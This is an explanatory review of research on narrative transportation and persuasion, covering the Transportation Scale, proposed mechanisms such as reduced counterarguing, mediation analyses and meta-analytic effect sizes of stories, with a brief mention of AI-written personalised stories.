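# How narrative transportation changes moral attitudes, and what AI-generated stories may do

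## What narrative transportation is and how its effects are counted

Narrative transportation is a state of absorption in which a person's attention, emotions and mental imagery all concentrate on a story's events. Novels, films, podcasts and spoken anecdotes can all cause it. Psychologists and communication researchers have studied it since the 1990s, mainly because people who become absorbed in a story often come away with beliefs and attitudes that fit the story. They call any change of mind or conduct that a story causes narrative persuasion. People have disagreed about the power of stories for much longer. *Stories in Action* (Walsh, Vaida and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Plato wanted playwrights and actors exiled from Athens, while Aristotle thought that tragedy helped people to understand themselves. The question now also applies to stories written by language models, the AI systems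 behind chatbots, which can write a story on request and fit it to a single reader.

### Stories and arguments

*Using narratives and storytelling to communicate science with nonexpert audiences* (Dahlstrom, 2014) gives a fairly standard definition of a narrative as a description of events that cause one another, happen over a particular stretch of time and affect particular characters. In an invented story about a refugee family, for example, shelling destroys the street where Samira runs a pharmacy, so she takes her two sons across a border, and they spend the winter in a camp because they have no papers. A leaflet in favour of admitting more refugees could cover the same ground without characters or a plot, by giving the number of people displaced, the average wait for papers and the share who later find work.

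Readers apply an argument's general claims to particular cases, but from a story's single case they infer what the world must be like for such things to happen. A statistic keeps its meaning outside the leaflet, whereas Samira's night at the border means little without what came before. People also judge an argument by its accuracy and a story by whether it is lifelike, and this difference probably matters most for persuasion. A sceptic can dispute the leaflet's employment figure, but Samira's story contains no figure to dispute, and a reader who knows that she is invented may still find her convincing. Dahlstrom thinks this partly explains why people can rarely counter a story with facts.

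Walsh and colleagues treat being a story as a matter of degree. In their example, John runs out of milk and goes to the shop for more. This has a character, an event in time and a cause, but hardly anyone would call it much of a story until a few lines later, when John notices the cashier's terrified face and realises that he has walked into an armed robbery. Two experiments on "narrative" may therefore have used very different materials, such as a nine-page account of a murder and a short patient testimonial.

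### From a metaphor to a questionnaire

In *Experiencing Narrative Worlds* (1993), the psychologist Richard Gerrig broke the familiar idea of getting lost in a book into parts. A traveller (the reader) uses some means of transport, and actions of their own, to go some distance from home. Parts of the home world become inaccessible on the way, and the traveller comes back somewhat changed. The inaccessibility and the change drew persuasion researchers to the metaphor, because a reader who temporarily loses access to contrary facts may accept more of what the story implies. But Gerrig put almost no limit on what counts as a narrative. A 2005 critique of the opening chapter, *Gerrig 1993*, objects that even the single word "Texas" would qualify if it set someone imagining, and that such a loose definition leaves no way to connect features of a text with effects on readers.

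Research on persuasion had dealt almost entirely with advocacy when Melanie Green and Timothy Brock, then at Ohio State University, published *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000). They pointed out that a leading graduate textbook from 1993 cited nothing on the persuasiveness of stories among its 2,800 references. Their paper introduced the Transportation Scale, a 15-item questionnaire that measures transportation and that people fill in after the story. Eleven items suit any story, and four concern how vividly the reader pictured particular people or things in it. Readers answer each item on a scale from 1 to 7, so totals run from 15 to 105.

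Green and Brock developed the scale on "Murder at the Mall", a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death, which they also used in most of their experiments on belief. To check the scale, they rewrote the plot so that a clown blowing bubbles makes the girl giggle. Among 38 students, the original story averaged 74 and the rewritten one 62, a difference in the expected direction. But 62 is slightly above the middle of the range, even though the rewritten story was designed to be dull, so a middling score is weak evidence that a reader was transported.

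Fifteen items are a lot for an online survey, and researchers had been dropping items as they saw fit, sometimes keeping only three. In 2015, Appel, Gnambs and colleagues introduced a standard six-item short form in *The Transportation Scale* to replace these improvised versions. Readers rate, for example, how far they could imagine themselves present at the scene and how strongly the story moved them. The score is the average of the six ratings. Suppose a reader of Samira's story gives 6 for imagining the scene from within, 5 for mental involvement, 6 for wanting to know the ending, 5 for being moved, and 4 each for the vividness of Samira and her elder son. The ratings add up to 30, so the score is 5.0.

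Whether 5.0 is a high score depends on which group of readers it is compared with. North American readers of two short stories, one about a bad date and one about a pregnancy, averaged 5.17 on the short form. The standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average, was 1.21, so the invented reader would be just below average. German-speaking readers of a text about organ donation averaged 3.32 with an SD of 1.15, so a 5.0 would be almost one and a half SDs above their average.

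Scores from the short and long forms correlate at about .94, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This figure is somewhat inflated because all six items on the short form also appear on the long one. When Appel and colleagues randomly gave people one form or the other, the average score was 4.52 on the long form and 5.17 on the short. They also found that about 70 percent of the variation in long-form scores came from a single common factor, overall absorption, which supports reporting a single score. An item about the story's relevance to everyday life was almost unrelated to that factor, so readers can evidently become absorbed in events that seem remote from their own lives.

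Transportation scores may not be comparable between media. *Transportation into Audio-visual Narratives* reports an experiment in which 125 people received the same narrative as text or as video, and their answers to the questionnaire items grouped together differently in the two formats. A higher average for a film than for a book could therefore reflect the questionnaire rather than greater transportation. The questionnaire needs further adjustments for stories written with AI. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study in which people write personalised stories about policy risks with suggestions from an AI, uses four items adapted from the short form. It leaves out the two items about named characters because no characters were common to all the stories, and it changes "reading" to "writing" for the participants who wrote. These changes are sensible, but they make the scores hard to compare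 with those of someone reading a novel.

All these versions rely on memory, since people rate the whole experience after it ends. Later researchers treat absorption as varying during a story. *Narrative Transportation*, a review by Green and Appel (2024), describes work in which viewers' attention narrowed at the most suspenseful points of film excerpts. In another study, the more absorbed participants also thought more about themselves and the real world. That finding is hard to reconcile with the original metaphor of a traveller who has left home behind, and Green and Appel now describe transportation as a fluctuating state in which people draw on their own experience as they follow the story.

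Several neighbouring concepts overlap with transportation:

- Identification means temporarily taking on the perspective, feelings and goals of a character, and it differs from transportation, as Isberner, Richter and colleagues (2018), in *Empowering Stories*, explain, in attaching to characters and not to the narrative as a whole.
- Presence, a concept that grew mainly out of research on virtual reality, is the sense of being physically in a place or in someone's company when a medium supplies both.
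- Flow is immersion in any activity whose difficulty matches a person's skill, which takes in rock climbing as well as reading.

Some other terms in the literature may refer to the same state as transportation. Scores on an alternative questionnaire for "narrative engagement" correlate with Transportation Scale scores at between .73 and .86, and Green and Appel regard the two states as similar or even identical. Transportability, by contrast, is a trait, defined as how easily a person tends to become absorbed in stories.

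### What a story might change

Suppose a reader answers questions after finishing Samira's story. If her estimate of how many refugees had skilled jobs before they fled has risen, the story has changed a belief, which is something she thinks is true. If she now rates refugees as more deserving of help, it has changed a moral attitude, which is a standing evaluation of a group. If she concludes that a guard acts wrongly when he turns back a family without papers, she has made a moral judgment about a particular act. A plan to give money to a resettlement charity is an intention, and the donation itself is behaviour.

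Any of these can change without the others. A reader can feel warmer towards refugees and still think that a state may close its border, or tick a box about donating without giving any money. A reader may also like Samira but decide that she is an exception. Green and Brock had readers rate the characters in their story separately from the beliefs that it implied, and it is worth checking whether a study of prejudice does the same.

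Published studies use these labels more loosely. The "beliefs" that Green and Brock measured included how often stabbings happen and whether psychiatric patients with passes to leave their institution should be free of supervision. The first is a belief in the ordinary sense, but the second is closer to a moral judgment because it is about what should happen. The wording of the question is usually a better guide to what changed than the name of the variable.

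### Compared with what

People who pick up a novel about refugees probably sympathise with refugees already, so a survey showing that its readers are more sympathetic than other people is weak evidence that the novel changed their attitudes. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing at random who receives the story, so that on average the groups differ in nothing else. This only works for what is assigned at random. If everyone reads the same story and the more absorbed readers turn out more sympathetic, they may have been more sympathetic before they started reading.

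What the comparison group receives matters as much as randomisation. In a hypothetical experiment with four large groups, everyone afterwards rates refugees from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation in each group is 25.

| Group | Average rating | Lead of the story group | Lead in SDs (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samira's story | 56 | – | – |
| No message | 50 | 6 | 0.24 |
| Placebo: an unrelated story | 51 | 5 | 0.20 |
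| Non-narrative: the same facts as a leaflet | 54 | 2 | 0.08 |

Comparing the story group with the group that received no message shows whether receiving the story makes any difference. Part of the story group's 6-point lead might come from spending a pleasant quarter of an hour reading any book. The placebo group also read a story, so comparing with it removes that part and shows whether this story's content matters. Here the lead is 5 points. Comparing with the leaflet group shows whether telling the facts as a story adds anything to stating them, and here it adds 2 points. A headline could call any of these three figures "the effect of the story".

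Placebo groups work best when they match the effort as well as the format. In *The As-If Machine*, for instance, the placebo group also wrote a narrative, while a separate group read a vignette. The non-narrative comparison is the hardest to control. *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?* lists what else tends to vary between messages in such studies, including emotional tone and how often the benefits and risks are mentioned. If Samira's story is sad and the leaflet is dry, the 2 points may be due to the sadness.

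Some experimenters instead compare two versions of a story, or two sets of stories. Isberner and colleagues had people read or watch Disney excerpts with either a determined heroine, such as Pocahontas, or a passive one, such as Cinderella, to see whether the audience's confidence in handling their own lives would rise or fall accordingly. A difference between the groups could mean that the determined heroines raised confidence or that the passive ones lowered it, which is one reason they also measured confidence at least a week beforehand.

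### How large is an effect

The last column of the table gives the effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups divided by the SD of the outcome. Dividing by the SD lets researchers compare a study that used a 100-point scale with one that used a 7-point scale.

$$d = \frac{56 - 51}{25} = 0.2$$

At d = 0.2, the average person in the story group gives a higher rating than about 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. This conversion assumes that ratings in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread. In a random pair with one person from each group, the story reader gives the higher rating about 56% of the time. Some researchers report a correlation, r, instead of d. With two groups of equal size, an r of 0.1 corresponds to a d of about 0.2.

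In the work on the short form, for example, Appel and colleagues cut stories into ten sections and shuffled the sections for half of their readers. Average transportation fell from 4.96 to 4.71 on the 7-point scale, with SDs of about 1.1, so d was roughly 0.22. Shuffling lowered transportation from 4.73 to 4.25 for the story about the date, but only from 5.21 to 5.17 for the one about the pregnancy. An average effect on attitudes can likewise come from a slight shift in everyone or a large shift in a few, and d alone is not enough to tell which.

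Effects of this size are also easy to miss. An experiment needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a d of 0.2. Isberner and colleagues had 77 people in total in their first experiment, which they calculated was enough to detect effects of about d = 0.64. When a small experiment does detect a modest effect, it tends to overestimate it, because only an overestimate is large enough to be statistically significant.

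For that reason, much of the evidence on stories comes from meta-analyses, in which researchers average the effect sizes from many studies of one question, giving more weight to the more precise studies. Researchers can also estimate how much the effect varies from study to study, but they cannot use a meta-analysis to correct a flaw that all the studies share.

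## How absorption in a story can change a belief

A reader who finishes Samira's story with a better opinion of refugees may have changed her mind in several ways. She may have accepted what the story implied without checking it, or followed the plot too closely to think of objections. She may have seen the border from Samira's point of view, gone from dread to relief along with her, or pictured the camp so clearly that it now resembles a memory. The story may have reminded her of how her own grandmother fled, or she may have learned from what happened to the people who helped Samira and those who did not. Researchers have proposed all of these explanations, and several could apply at once. Much of the evidence for them starts from the observation that more absorbed readers tend to agree more with the story.

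### Absorbed readers and their beliefs

In the first experiment of their 2000 paper, Green and Brock gave 97 students "Murder at the Mall", labelled either as a newspaper report or as a magazine short story. The text came from a book about how the body dies, and its author was not campaigning about crime or psychiatry. The students answered questions about the beliefs the plot implies and then filled in the Transportation Scale. Green and Brock split the students at the median score into a more absorbed half, who averaged 81, and a less absorbed half, who averaged 63. The more absorbed half thought stabbings were more frequent. They also favoured tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, by 96 points to 87 on a 120-point scale (d = 0.4), though this difference just missed statistical significance.

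The label made no difference to absorption and hardly any to beliefs. In the third experiment, with 274 students, some readers learned that the events were a doctor's dream, and even they were about as absorbed and persuaded as the rest. When Green and Brock pooled the data from their first three experiments, the more absorbed readers held beliefs closer to the story's on all four topics.

Later researchers found the same pattern with many other stories. In *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (2014), van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues combined 132 effect sizes from 76 published and unpublished articles on what makes people more absorbed in a story and what follows from it. Transportation correlated at .33 on average with beliefs, attitudes and intentions that fit the story, so it accounts for about 11 percent of the variation in them. This is a respectable figure for social psychology,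 but a correlation does not show that absorption changed anyone's mind.

### Accepting and objecting

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people initially believe whatever they read or hear, and that disbelieving it takes additional effort. Someone relaxing with a novel has little reason to make that effort. Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis (1997), in *What readers bring to the processing of fictional texts*, tested this idea with stories containing weak, unsupported assertions. (Earlier experiments had used "mental illness is contagious".) Students read a story set either at their own school or at another one. The researchers expected a familiar setting to make students think hard enough to reject the assertions, and only the story set at the other school changed students' beliefs. They concluded that readers of fiction have to actively work to disbelieve what they read.

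Wheeler, Green and Brock (1999), in *Fictional narratives change beliefs*, then ran three exact replications. Students again became more inclined to accept what the characters asserted in conversation, but it made no difference which school the story was set at. The replications therefore support the claim that readers absorb unsupported assertions from fiction, but not the claim that closer thought protects them, which relied on a difference between the two schools. Students might also accept an assertion merely because it sounds familiar from an earlier encounter. Gerrig and Rapp (2004), in *Psychological Processes Underlying Literary Impact*, still concluded that readers need deliberate effort to reject what they learn from literary stories.

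A reader could accept claims by default without being absorbed. According to the hypothesis of reduced counterarguing, absorption matters because a reader caught up in Samira's escape has neither the wish nor the spare attention to think of objections. Researchers usually measure objections by asking people to list their thoughts and then counting the unfavourable ones. This method failed with "Murder at the Mall" because students wrote things like "Horrifying", which is neither for nor against any belief about psychiatric patients.

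Green and Brock therefore invented a task they called "Pinocchio circling". In their second experiment, 69 students went back over the story and circled anything that seemed false to them. The more absorbed half circled about 4 passages on average, and the less absorbed half between 10 and 11. This fits the hypothesis, but noticing false passages may also have made students less absorbed. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read about a gay man at his college fraternity reunion. Those who found the story more realistic were also more absorbed, but here too the realism may have caused the absorption.

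Experiments that compare stories with other messages are more informative here, because the experimenter decides who gets the story. Ratcliff and Sun (2020), in *Overcoming resistance through narratives*, combined 15 effect sizes from nine such experiments. Stories provoked less counterarguing than non-narrative messages (average r = −.13, or d of roughly 0.26), although results varied considerably between studies. People who were more transported also resisted less (r = −.15), but the experimenters did not control how transported people were.

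Less scrutiny can help or hurt the persuader, because a reader who thinks less about the facts in a story may miss the strength of a good case as well as the weakness of a poor one. *Strategic Storytelling* reports three experiments on this question, in which putting facts into a story could either increase or reduce their persuasive power.

### Characters, feelings and memories

Identification also changes the reader's viewpoint, so that they see the guard from Samira's side of the border. Writers can encourage this through their choice of narrator. Green and Appel describe a meta-analysis of 16 health studies in which first-person stories produced more identification than third-person stories, but not significantly more transportation, so it should be possible to change one without the other. In most data, however, the two are hard to separate. When Isberner and colleagues showed people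 strong or passive Disney heroines, transportation and identification correlated at .88. With so few viewers high on one and low on the other, researchers cannot determine statistically which one mattered.

Liking a character is a weaker bond than identification, and it seems to explain less of a story's effect on beliefs. Green and Brock found that liking the murdered girl and her older sibling could account for the link between transportation and only one belief, that crime does not pay.

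Many stories also lead the audience through a sequence of feelings, such as fear followed by relief in a thriller. According to the proposal about emotional shifts, these changes matter more than any single emotion because they hold people's attention and carry them on to the next event. Green and Appel describe a relevant experiment in which viewers saw *Memento* or *Pulp Fiction* either in the original scrambled order or recut into chronological order. The original versions created more suspense and transportation, even though the events were the same. But suspense and transportation don't show whether a film changed anyone's beliefs. To test persuasion, researchers would have to reorder Samira's story in a similar way and then ask the audience about refugees.

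Imagery could persuade by making a story resemble direct experience, which is a powerful source of attitudes. Green and Brock noticed that many students forgot whether their story had been labeled fact or fiction, most often remembering fiction as true. They suggested that vivid scenes leave memories much like those of real events. Inattention probably explains part of the forgetting, because when readers in their fourth experiment had to confirm the label before starting, only one of 84 fiction readers got it wrong afterwards.

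There is also little evidence that imagery or emotion persuades readers on its own. The full Transportation Scale predicted beliefs consistently across the first three experiments, but neither its imagery items nor its emotional items did so alone. Green and Brock took this as evidence that transportation is a blend of attention, imagery and feeling. A simpler explanation is that scores based on three or four items are noisy.

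A story may also change a belief by reminding readers of real events that support it. If Samira's night at the border reminds a reader of what her grandmother told her about fleeing a war, the reader now has a real example as well as the invented one. Green and Appel cite studies by Anne Hamby and colleagues in which memories that supported the story statistically accounted for the link between transportation and beliefs. A reader whose memories contradict the story may instead become critical of it and stop being absorbed. If beliefs change in this way, the same text should work well for some people and badly for others, depending on their past.

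Finally, people can learn which behavior is rewarded or punished by watching what happens to others, including characters. The murderer in "Murder at the Mall" gains nothing from his crime, and readers who were more absorbed agreed more strongly that crime does not pay, even though they also thought the world less just. Gerrig and Rapp describe experiments in which how causes and consequences unfolded affected readers' judgments of characters and outcomes, and they argue that readers may apply such lessons to their own lives. To isolate the effect of rewards and punishments, an experimenter would need two versions of a story that differ only in the consequences of a character's action. In Samira's story, a pharmacist who hides her might be thanked in one version and arrested in the other.

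### Three models

Three models combine these routes in different ways. In Green and Brock's transportation-imagery model (2002), a story persuades by evoking vivid images and transporting the reader. A transported reader raises fewer objections, has something close to first-hand experience, and forms attachments to the characters, and any of these may change a belief. Van Laer and colleagues extended the model with a list of conditions that make transportation more likely. Kinnebrock and Bilandzic point out in *How to Make a Story Work* that because such research emphasizes the reader's state, it generally leaves unclear which features of a text make it absorbing and persuasive.

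Michael Slater and Donna Rouner started from the elaboration likelihood model, the standard account of how arguments persuade. In that model, people who are willing and able to think about a message weigh its arguments, and everyone else relies on cues such as the speaker's expertise. In 2002, Slater and Rouner extended the model to stories. They proposed that absorption and involvement with characters replace these two processes, and that both suppress counterarguing. An appealing plot, good production, characters who resemble the audience and an unobtrusive persuasive purpose all help.

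In Emily Moyer-Gusé's entertainment overcoming resistance model (2008), different kinds of involvement reduce resistance in different ways. People often resist when they feel pushed to change, which psychologists call reactance. Absorption in the plot prevents reactance because the audience does not notice the attempt to persuade. A bond with a character creates trust, so people will listen to a message from her that they would reject from a campaigner.

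The models predict different effects if a charity prints its logo on every page of Samira's story. Slater and Rouner, and Moyer-Gusé, would expect the story to be less persuasive, because an obvious persuasive purpose invites objections. In the transportation-imagery model, the logo makes the story less persuasive only if it interferes with absorption. The models also differ over readers who have no objection to refugees. A story has little resistance to remove in such readers, but its images and feelings could still influence them. A reader who grows fond of Samira but finds the plot dull should be persuadable on Moyer-Gusé's account, but much less so if transportation is essential.

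Few studies can show which model has the order of events right. Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe (2021), in *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects*, note that most researchers measure transportation and counterarguing in the same set of questions after the message. The answers cannot show whether transportation suppressed counterarguing or a lack of counterarguing allowed transportation.

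### Does transportation cause the change?

The usual way to study a route is mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that runs through some intermediate variable and a part that does not. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, did this with seven studies that compared stories with non-narrative messages and measured at least some aspect of transportation. People who received a story scored 0.21 higher on transportation. With the type of message held constant, each additional unit of transportation went with a change of 0.05 in the outcome. The part of the effect that runs through transportation is the product of the two, and adding the direct effect of 0.13 gives the total:

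$$0.13 + (0.21 \times 0.05) \approx 0.13 + 0.01 = 0.14$$

Only about 7 percent of the advantage of stories over other messages passed through measured transportation. This indirect effect was barely statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.022). At later follow-ups, stories still had their advantage, but the second step had fallen to 0.03 and the indirect effect was no longer significant.

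These estimates could be too low. The studies measured transportation in different ways, one of them with imagery items only, and measuring a mediator imprecisely makes the effect through it look weaker. Oschatz and Marker calculated that they had less than a 50% chance of detecting a transportation effect of 0.2 on the outcome. Still, 0.05 is far below the .33 that van Laer and colleagues found. A simple correlation between absorption and agreement also reflects every other reason people who enjoy a story might agree with it.

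The estimate for the second step could also be too high, because the experimenters assigned the messages at random but not the absorption. A woman whose grandmother was a refugee may be both more absorbed and more sympathetic because of that family history, and in the analysis her sympathy will look like an effect of her absorption.

Even a weak common cause could produce a correlation above 0.05 between absorption and sympathy. If family history correlated at 0.25 with both, it would produce a correlation of about 0.06 between them (0.25 × 0.25), even if absorption had no effect. Many things could be such a cause. A summary of van Laer and colleagues' results on the research blog OnFiction (2014) lists familiarity with the genre, higher education and being female among the factors associated with greater transportation, and education or gender may well affect attitudes too.

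Green and Brock checked for one version of this problem in a side study. They asked 50 students about their beliefs five to nine weeks before the students read the story, and those beliefs did not significantly predict how absorbed the students became. With only 50 students, though, the study could have missed a weak or moderate relationship.

It would be better to change transportation directly, but this has proved difficult. In their second experiment, Green and Brock told some readers of "Murder at the Mall" to immerse themselves as an actor would ("You are now Joan Mason!"), and told others to look for words too hard for a nine-year-old. Transportation averaged 74 in the first group and 65 in the second, but with so few students the difference was not reliable. Several students in the second group reported that they had tried to follow the instructions but got caught up in the story.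 In the third experiment, the acting instructions made no difference.

The fourth experiment worked, probably because the story was less gripping and because readers had to confirm that they understood their task. In "Two Were Left", a starving boy and his dog, stranded on an iceberg, each resist the temptation to kill the other until a pilot rescues them. About 165 students either read the story normally or looked for difficult words in it. Transportation averaged 64 for the normal readers and 59 for those looking for difficult words. On a 7-point scale, the two groups' agreement with beliefs about loyalty and friendship averaged 4.86 and 4.65, a difference of about 0.34 standard deviations. Students who read an unrelated story or none averaged 4.50.

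This is better evidence than a correlation, but hunting for words distracts people as well as lowering transportation. Those who did it made slightly more mistakes about the plot, and when Green and Brock adjusted for those mistakes, the difference in beliefs was no longer significant (p = .10). The difference remained significant when they used another measure of comprehension.

Isberner and colleagues changed only what people expected of the story, keeping the story and the audience's task the same. Before watching a short film about a man without arms or legs who becomes a circus star, 56 people read either a glowing review or a harsh one. Those who read the glowing review were more transported (6.05 versus 5.36 on a 7-point scale). Their belief that they controlled their own lives also rose more, by 0.28 points compared with 0.06. Confidence in handling difficult situations, a very similar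 outcome, rose equally little in both groups. Transportation may not explain the change in belief, because the review changed identification at least as much, and praise for a moving film may make people receptive to its message without absorbing them further.

Isberner and colleagues list other experiments in which researchers changed transportation but saw no corresponding change in persuasion. Transportation probably contributes to belief change, since two quite different manipulations changed both, but it seems unlikely to be the main reason stories persuade better than other messages. In Oschatz and Marker's analysis, most of the advantage came from other sources, perhaps including psychological closeness, the sense that an event is near to one's own life.

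### One story and three audiences

Xu and colleagues tested how far such findings carry over across audiences. They wrote a 671-word story about Alisha and Jason, working parents in Denver who struggle to find affordable childcare, and a 521-word argument for the same policies. They randomly assigned people in three American samples to the story or the argument and asked every sample the same questions. The table gives the difference between the story and the argument in standard deviations.

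| Sample | Transportation | Counterarguing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,747 adults from a national panel | 0.12 lower with the story | 0.16 higher with the story |
| 297 state legislators | No difference | 0.32 higher with the story |
| 500 online volunteers | 0.34 higher with the story | No reliable difference |

Only the results from the online volunteers came close to what the models predict. In the national sample, the story was less absorbing than the argument and provoked more objections, yet it still raised support for the policies among people who had opposed them. It must have persuaded them in a way that neither measure captured. Among the legislators, the story backfired, making them less willing to promote the policies. This was apparently because of Republicans who already opposed the policies, and in this group the extra counterarguing probably did contribute.

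The measure of counterarguing may be unreliable, however, because its correlation with support for the policies ranged from −.66 to −.88. At −.88, asking people whether they objected to the message may have been almost the same as asking whether they opposed the policy. If so, studies that use such questions will tend to find that counterarguing seems to explain persuasion, whatever the real mechanism is.

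Since the texts and questions were identical, the differences must come from the people or the circumstances. Childcare was a live political issue for the legislators, who would have had to find the money. The volunteers answered in May 2020, after the pandemic had closed many childcare centres. Xu and colleagues also excluded anyone who spent less than 20 seconds on a message, which removed a third of the national sample but only 5 percent of the volunteers. The researchers doubt that timing explains everything, and note that most research on narrative persuasion has relied on students and online volunteers, the kind of audience in which their own story worked as the theory predicts.

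## How large the effects of stories are

A charity considering publishing Samira's story needs to know whether the story will change readers at all, and whether it will change them more than a leaflet with the same facts. People easily mistake an answer to the first question for an answer to the second. According to *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review of research on misinformation, studies that report that corrections told as stories succeed often compared them with no correction rather than a plain one.

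### Stories compared with no message

Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, averaged studies in which the comparison group received no message or an irrelevant one. Exposure to a story correlated at .17 with beliefs that fit the story, .19 with attitudes, .17 with intentions and .23 with behaviour. For two groups of equal size, the correlation for attitudes converts to an effect size like this:

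$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} = \frac{2 \times 0.19}{\sqrt{1-0.19^2}} \approx 0.39$$

The same formula gives 0.35 for beliefs and intentions and 0.47 for behaviour, although the behaviour figure comes from only five studies with 978 people.

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) covers 377 findings from 77 randomised experiments on film, television, radio drama and podcasts, with 24,380 participants in 12 countries. It excludes printed stories, and the search for studies ended in 2020. In 63 of the experiments, the comparison group received nothing or an unrelated message. The other 14 compared a story with a non-narrative message containing equivalent information. The table shows both sets of results in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

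| Outcome | Story versus no message or placebo | Story versus non-narrative message |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.40) | 0.44 (−0.54 to 1.43) |
| Beliefs | 0.32 (0.08 to 0.55) | 0.01 (−0.32 to 0.34) |
| Intentions | 0.30 (0.11 to 0.48) | 0.11 (−0.25 to 0.47) |
| Behaviour | 0.21 (0.01 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| Priorities | 0.16 (−0.13 to 0.46) | No studies |
| Social norms | 0.06 (−0.19 to 0.30) | 0.08 (−1.86 to 2.01) |
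| All outcomes | 0.236 (0.139 to 0.332) | 0.231 (−0.133 to 0.595) |

Stories change people, compared with no message or a placebo. On a 100-point rating of refugees with a standard deviation of 25, an effect of 0.236 standard deviations would be about 6 points. The results are unclear for priorities (how important people think an issue is) and social norms (what they think others do or approve of). Only four studies measured priorities and eight measured norms, so the intervals include both no effect and one as large as the effect on attitudes.

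These averages are lower than Braddock and Dillard's, perhaps because Rahmani and colleagues had many more field experiments to include. They may still be slightly inflated by how some effects were coded. When it was unclear which way a story should move an outcome, Rahmani and colleagues recorded the size of the effect without its sign, so two chance results of +0.1 and −0.1 would average 0.1 instead of zero.

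The size of the effect also depends a good deal on the comparison group. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of Entertainment-Education interventions* (Doré, Rebitschek and colleagues, 2025) combined 39 controlled trials of health messages embedded in popular entertainment. The average effect was 0.60 when the comparison group was passive, such as a waiting list, but only 0.19 when it was active, such as a group given plain health information.

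Rahmani and colleagues say in a footnote that they know of few experiments in which a story broadly changed what people value. This may be the most important qualification for anyone interested in values. Attitudes usually change only on the issue the story deals with, so an effect of 0.28 on attitudes to refugees would not mean that the audience had become more compassionate in general.

### In the laboratory and in the field

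Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.322 in laboratory experiments (0.188 to 0.455), 0.276 in online experiments (−0.018 to 0.570) and 0.112 in field experiments (−0.080 to 0.303). The interval for field experiments includes zero, but also effects nearly as large as the laboratory average.

The setting may explain part of the gap. Laboratory participants have little to do but watch, and they often answer questions about the story's topic minutes later, when they may guess what the researchers hope to find. In a village hall, people chat or arrive late, and they have seen and heard many other things by the time an interviewer calls. But the two kinds of experiment also use different stories, topics and audiences, so the averages alone cannot show how much of the gap comes from the setting.

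Wilke, Green and Tan (2021), in *Encouraging Community Action Against Teacher Absenteeism*, tested the same videos in both settings in rural Uganda. (Green here is the political scientist Donald Green, not Melanie Green.) In three episodes of about four minutes each, parents discover that teachers have stopped coming to class and band together until an official steps in. For the laboratory-like test, interviewers used a tablet to show 689 people either these videos or videos about domestic violence. Shortly afterwards, they asked each person what they would do about an absent teacher, such as raise the issue at the village meeting or send the child to school in another village.

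For the field test, the researchers showed the videos during commercial breaks in feature films at a free festival, which more than 10,000 adults in 112 villages attended. Two months later, interviewers returned with a seemingly unrelated survey. People who had seen the videos were still more willing to act than people in villages that had seen videos on other subjects, but the effect was smaller than in the tablet test. Their opinions had changed on absent teachers but not on whether school funding should be a priority.

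Wilke and colleagues report a field effect of 0.4 standard deviations, which is not comparable with the smaller laboratory average in the meta-analysis. They divided by the spread between village averages, which is normally much narrower than the spread between individuals.

Results from other meta-analyses are less clear. Oschatz and Marker found that the immediate advantage of stories over other messages was 0.26 in the laboratory and 0.12 in the field, but they had only four laboratory studies and the difference could be due to chance. Doré and colleagues mention an earlier meta-analysis in which field studies showed larger effects than experiments, but that meta-analysis consisted mostly of observational studies, which lack random assignment.

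### Stories made to teach and stories made to entertain

Rahmani and colleagues covered both stories made to change a particular outcome, such as a radio serial against domestic violence, and stories made to entertain, such as *The Hunger Games*. The average effects were almost identical, at 0.233 and 0.241 respectively.

This comparison doesn't establish that the two kinds are equally persuasive. Researchers mostly tested the teaching stories in the field, where effects are smaller, and the entertaining ones in the laboratory. The teaching stories might do better under equal conditions. The topics also differed, with nearly all the health studies using purpose-made stories and nearly all the studies of prejudice using existing programmes. Effects on prejudice were somewhat larger than on other outcomes (p < .10). On the other hand, researchers who commission a story can build it around the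 outcome they will measure, while those who study an existing film have to find an outcome that fits it.

Ordinary entertainment can also fail to persuade. In *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018) expected an episode of *The X-Files* to strengthen belief in conspiracies. In the episode, FBI agents Mulder and Scully uncover a plot by a global elite to take over the United States with alien technology. In the first experiment, 78 Belgians watched the whole episode at home. About half rated their agreement with three claims before watching, and the rest did so afterwards. One claim was that some groups secretly possess extremely advanced military technology. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement averaged 4.83 before the episode and 4.35 after it. The difference was the opposite of what they expected, but it could be due to chance (p = .086).

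Nera and colleagues then registered a prediction that the episode would backfire and tested it on 166 people in the UK. This time viewers read a summary and watched only the last eight minutes. They found no difference in either direction. Across both experiments, the data fitted the hypothesis of no effect about 20 times better than that of a positive effect. That comparison covered a range of positive effects, including large ones, so it's weaker evidence against an effect as small as the field average of 0.112.

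Viewers in both experiments rated their enjoyment at nearly 5 out of 7, so boredom does not seem to be the reason. Nera and colleagues suggest that the aliens made the plot too implausible and too remote from viewers' lives. They contrast the story with Oliver Stone's film *JFK*, which Stone presented as the product of careful research and which did change beliefs about the Kennedy assassination. Viewers may also have been wary of agreeing with a conspiracy theory because such theories are widely ridiculed.

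They also suggest that the episode contains claims about a conspiracy but little support for them. In *Camino*, a Spanish film that made viewers more critical of the Catholic organisation Opus Dei, a family's religious principles get in the way of a girl's cancer treatment. The plot gives viewers a reason to think that such principles do harm. Samira's story is closer to *Camino* in this respect, because it shows what happens to a family without papers.

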